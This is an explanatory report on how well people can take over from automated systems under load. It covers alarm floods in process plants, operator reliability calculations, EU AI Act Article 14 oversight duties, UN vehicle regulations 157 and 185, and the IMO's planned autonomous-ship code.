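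Manual throughput takes the longest to test. In a half-hour exercise at Swanwick, staff would have calmly entered flight plans at the expected rate, with hours of stored data still left. The problem becomes obvious only when someone compares that rate with the rate at which plans arrive.

As with drivers' takeover times, the slowest results matter as much as the average. If nine crews each take six minutes and a tenth crew takes 14, the average is 6.8 minutes, but one of the ten crews has missed a ten-minute limit.

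### Why a single clean alarm overstates readiness

A simpler test uses one alarm on an otherwise quiet screen. The operator can tell from the sound that the test has begun, has nothing to search through, and has little reason to suspect a false alarm. The test may measure two of the six handover steps, acting and stabilising, fairly well, but it makes noticing and finding almost effortless.

*When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the operators at Milford Haven did not respond to the high-level alarm on the flare drum, the vessel that overfilled before the explosion, and attributes this to the alarm flood. Most trained operators would probably have caught that alarm on its own, and a test with no other alarms would have rated them as ready.

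The simple test is still useful because it can reveal a broken control without the confusion of an alarm flood, and a crew that fails it does not need a harder test.

Even with a realistic alarm flood, a simulator test may overstate how well operators perform, because distrust of alarms builds up over weeks and people in a simulator expect alarms to matter. Testers can check for this by comparing simulator results with the plant's logs of how quickly operators act on real alarms.

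### Counting an operator's response as a layer of protection

Process-safety engineers think of a plant's defences as layers, such as an alarm that prompts an operator to act, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. If the layers fail independently, engineers multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance that a hazard will get past all of them.

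The usual limit for an ordinary alarm is a failure probability of 0.1, meaning that the operator's response prevents the accident at least nine times in ten. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes a function as "low integrity" if the company claims a failure probability of 0.1 or higher, and as a safety instrumented system if it claims a lower one. The relevant good practice for safety instrumented systems in the process industries is the international standard IEC 61511, which allows an operator to be part of the system.

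HSE expects certain things of both kinds:

- The function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that the operator uses to carry it out.
- The company classes the alarm as "highly managed", which brings extra requirements for matters such as documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

Engineers normally also want a simple written response procedure, enough time to carry it out, and an alarm that does not depend on the equipment whose failure it reports.

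The 0.1 probability of failure has to cover the whole chain of sensor, operator and valve. If the sensor fails 2% of the time and the valve 3%, the operator can fail only about 5% of the time. HSE's guidance does not specify what reliability to assign to an operator. It warns that methods for estimating human reliability must be applied by experts and are prone to user error.

A company could instead try to measure the failure probability by testing its crews. If the true probability is 0.1, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 tests. A plant with five crews, each tested twice a year, would need about three years without a failure to support a claim of 0.1 with 95% confidence. A claim of 0.01 would take 299 tests without a failure, or about 30 years. A few successful drills are therefore weak evidence for the number in the risk calculation, and companies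 have to rely largely on judgement about the design and the training.

### What a flood does to the calculation

Suppose that a fault which could overfill a vessel occurs once in ten years. The operator's response has a failure probability of 0.1, and a relief system behind it has one of 0.01:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The next table shows what happens if the operator always misses the alarm during a flood.

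| Faults that come with a flood | Operator's overall failure probability | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| Half | 0.55 | About 1,800 years |
| All | 1 | 1,000 years |

If only one dangerous fault in ten comes with an alarm flood, the plant can meet the 0.1 limit only if the operator never fails at any other time. The relevant measure is the share of dangerous faults that come with a flood, rather than the share of time the plant spends in flood. Even if a plant is in flood less than 1% of the time, the share of faults could be far higher, because the fault that endangers the vessel often causes the flood.

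Adding a second alarm helps less if the two alarms don't fail independently. Two independent alarms that each fail with a probability of 0.1 would both fail with a probability of 0.01. If both go to the same operator, and an alarm flood defeats both in one fault out of ten, the combined failure probability is about 0.11, slightly worse than the 0.1 claimed for one alarm.

Alarm equipment can also fail. exida describes the fire at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, where a failed level sensor kept the tank's high-level alarm from sounding. A separate safety switch then failed to raise an alarm or shut off the incoming fuel. Operators cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds, so a takeover test that starts at the control-room screen leaves part of the company's claim untested.

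### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, says that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system, has to enable the people assigned to this job to:

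- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities go well beyond a stop button and cover several of the problems that accidents have exposed. But the provider has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit, workload or takeover test. Under this wording, a regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the person cannot find the important alarm in time, and a provider could answer that it supplied the display, the stop control and the instructions.

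The article's rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes closest to requiring a particular human action. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Even this rule does not limit how many matches the two people may have to check per hour.

Under the AI Act, the provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering over-reliance between the two. A realistic takeover test needs both parties, because the provider controls the alarms and the deployer controls the shifts, staffing and practice.

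These requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that both dates apply to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

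### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of level 3 driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and specifies what happens when the car signals the driver to take over.

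| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switch off entertainment on its displays, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Escalate the warning and add a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| End of the manoeuvre | Stand still with its hazard lights on, and stay there until someone moves it manually |

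After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car that does not slow down earlier travels about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and about 160 more while braking, and stops after about 19 seconds in total. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it.

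Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in driving studies, though some people reading a newspaper took much longer. Under this rule, if the driver takes too long to respond, the car stops rather than continuing uncontrolled, but stopping may still be dangerous on a fast road.

The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls. Without them, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. A driver who blinks and moves is probably awake but may not be aware of the surrounding traffic.

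Other provisions guard against problems seen in earlier accidents:

- If a driver responds to the request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system may hand over only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.
- Switching the system off must not start another function that continuously steers the car or controls its speed, a trap like the one MCAS created on the 737 MAX.
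- Emergency braking must stay on after the driver takes over, whereas Volvo's system was off while Uber's software was driving.

The car may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it predicts that the input would cause an imminent collision. This could save a driver who grabs the wheel in panic, but a false detection could block a correct manoeuvre.

The manufacturer must demonstrate much of this to a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests. The demonstration covers how the car requests a takeover, monitors the driver and stops, but the takeover provisions set no pass mark for how well ordinary drivers regain control. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in its original text in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets takeover warnings have priority over other warnings and requires the manufacturer to declare the order of priority. This declaration is useful,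 but nobody has to show that drivers can pick out the takeover request among other warnings.

The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules up for amendment in June 2026, so some details may change.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

At the same June session, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel sets because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One set, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object, and an official quoted by CTV News expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

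The new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the safety case to demonstrate that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

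This requires proof about the car's driving, which is reasonable for a vehicle that may have no steering wheel. Some designs still involve people. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) covers responses to instructions from road safety agents, who direct traffic. One class of system could transfer control to a "fallback user", and manufacturers could also use remote intervention or let the agent drive. A manufacturer that relies on such people could include a takeover test under load in its safety case, and a strict authority might insist on one. Because there are so few fixed pass marks, the quality of that evidence is likely to vary between manufacturers and authorities. Remote intervention also depends on how many staff are free when many cars need help, which California's rules leave largely to the companies.

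### The code for autonomous ships

Under its 2025 timetable, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. An IMO working group had agreed in 2023 that each ship should have a human master, possibly ashore, with the means to intervene when necessary.

That principle requires a person and a control, but it does not by itself require proof that the master could use the control during a blackout like the one on the *Viking Sky* while relying only on the ship's sensors.

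### What each rule asks companies to prove

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Main requirement | Proof of human takeover under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE guidance | In use | A managed alarm, with a limit on the claim for an ordinary one | Leaves the estimate of operator reliability to specialists |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Abilities to understand, override and stop the system | No specific test |
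| UN Regulation 157 | In force | A timed request, driver monitoring and an automatic stop | No; the proof concerns the car |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected in January 2027 | A safety case and monitoring after sale | Possible within the safety case, but no general pass mark |
| IMO code | Planned as voluntary first, mandatory from 2032 | A responsible master who can intervene | Not required by the 2023 principle |

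Rules for other machines have a similar emphasis. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and FAA standards. It argues that current requirements concentrate on technical correctness and do not adequately cover the teamwork that safety depends on.

An authority can test an automatic stop far more consistently than a driver's takeover. It approves a car once, before anyone knows who will drive it, and a test with 30 volunteers reveals little about how millions of owners would respond. Where an automatic stop is safe, proving that it works may protect people better than any takeover test. This argument is much weaker for a refinery or a ship, where the company knows exactly who will be on duty and may have no safe way to stop quickly.

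Regulators could also learn from real takeovers. Regulation 157 already requires cars to record each takeover request with its cause, and how the driver switched the system off. If the times are accurate, regulators could use these records to measure how long unprepared drivers take to take over, and whether they take over more slowly after several needless requests. The records would not show whether a driver who took the wheel in three seconds had understood the traffic.
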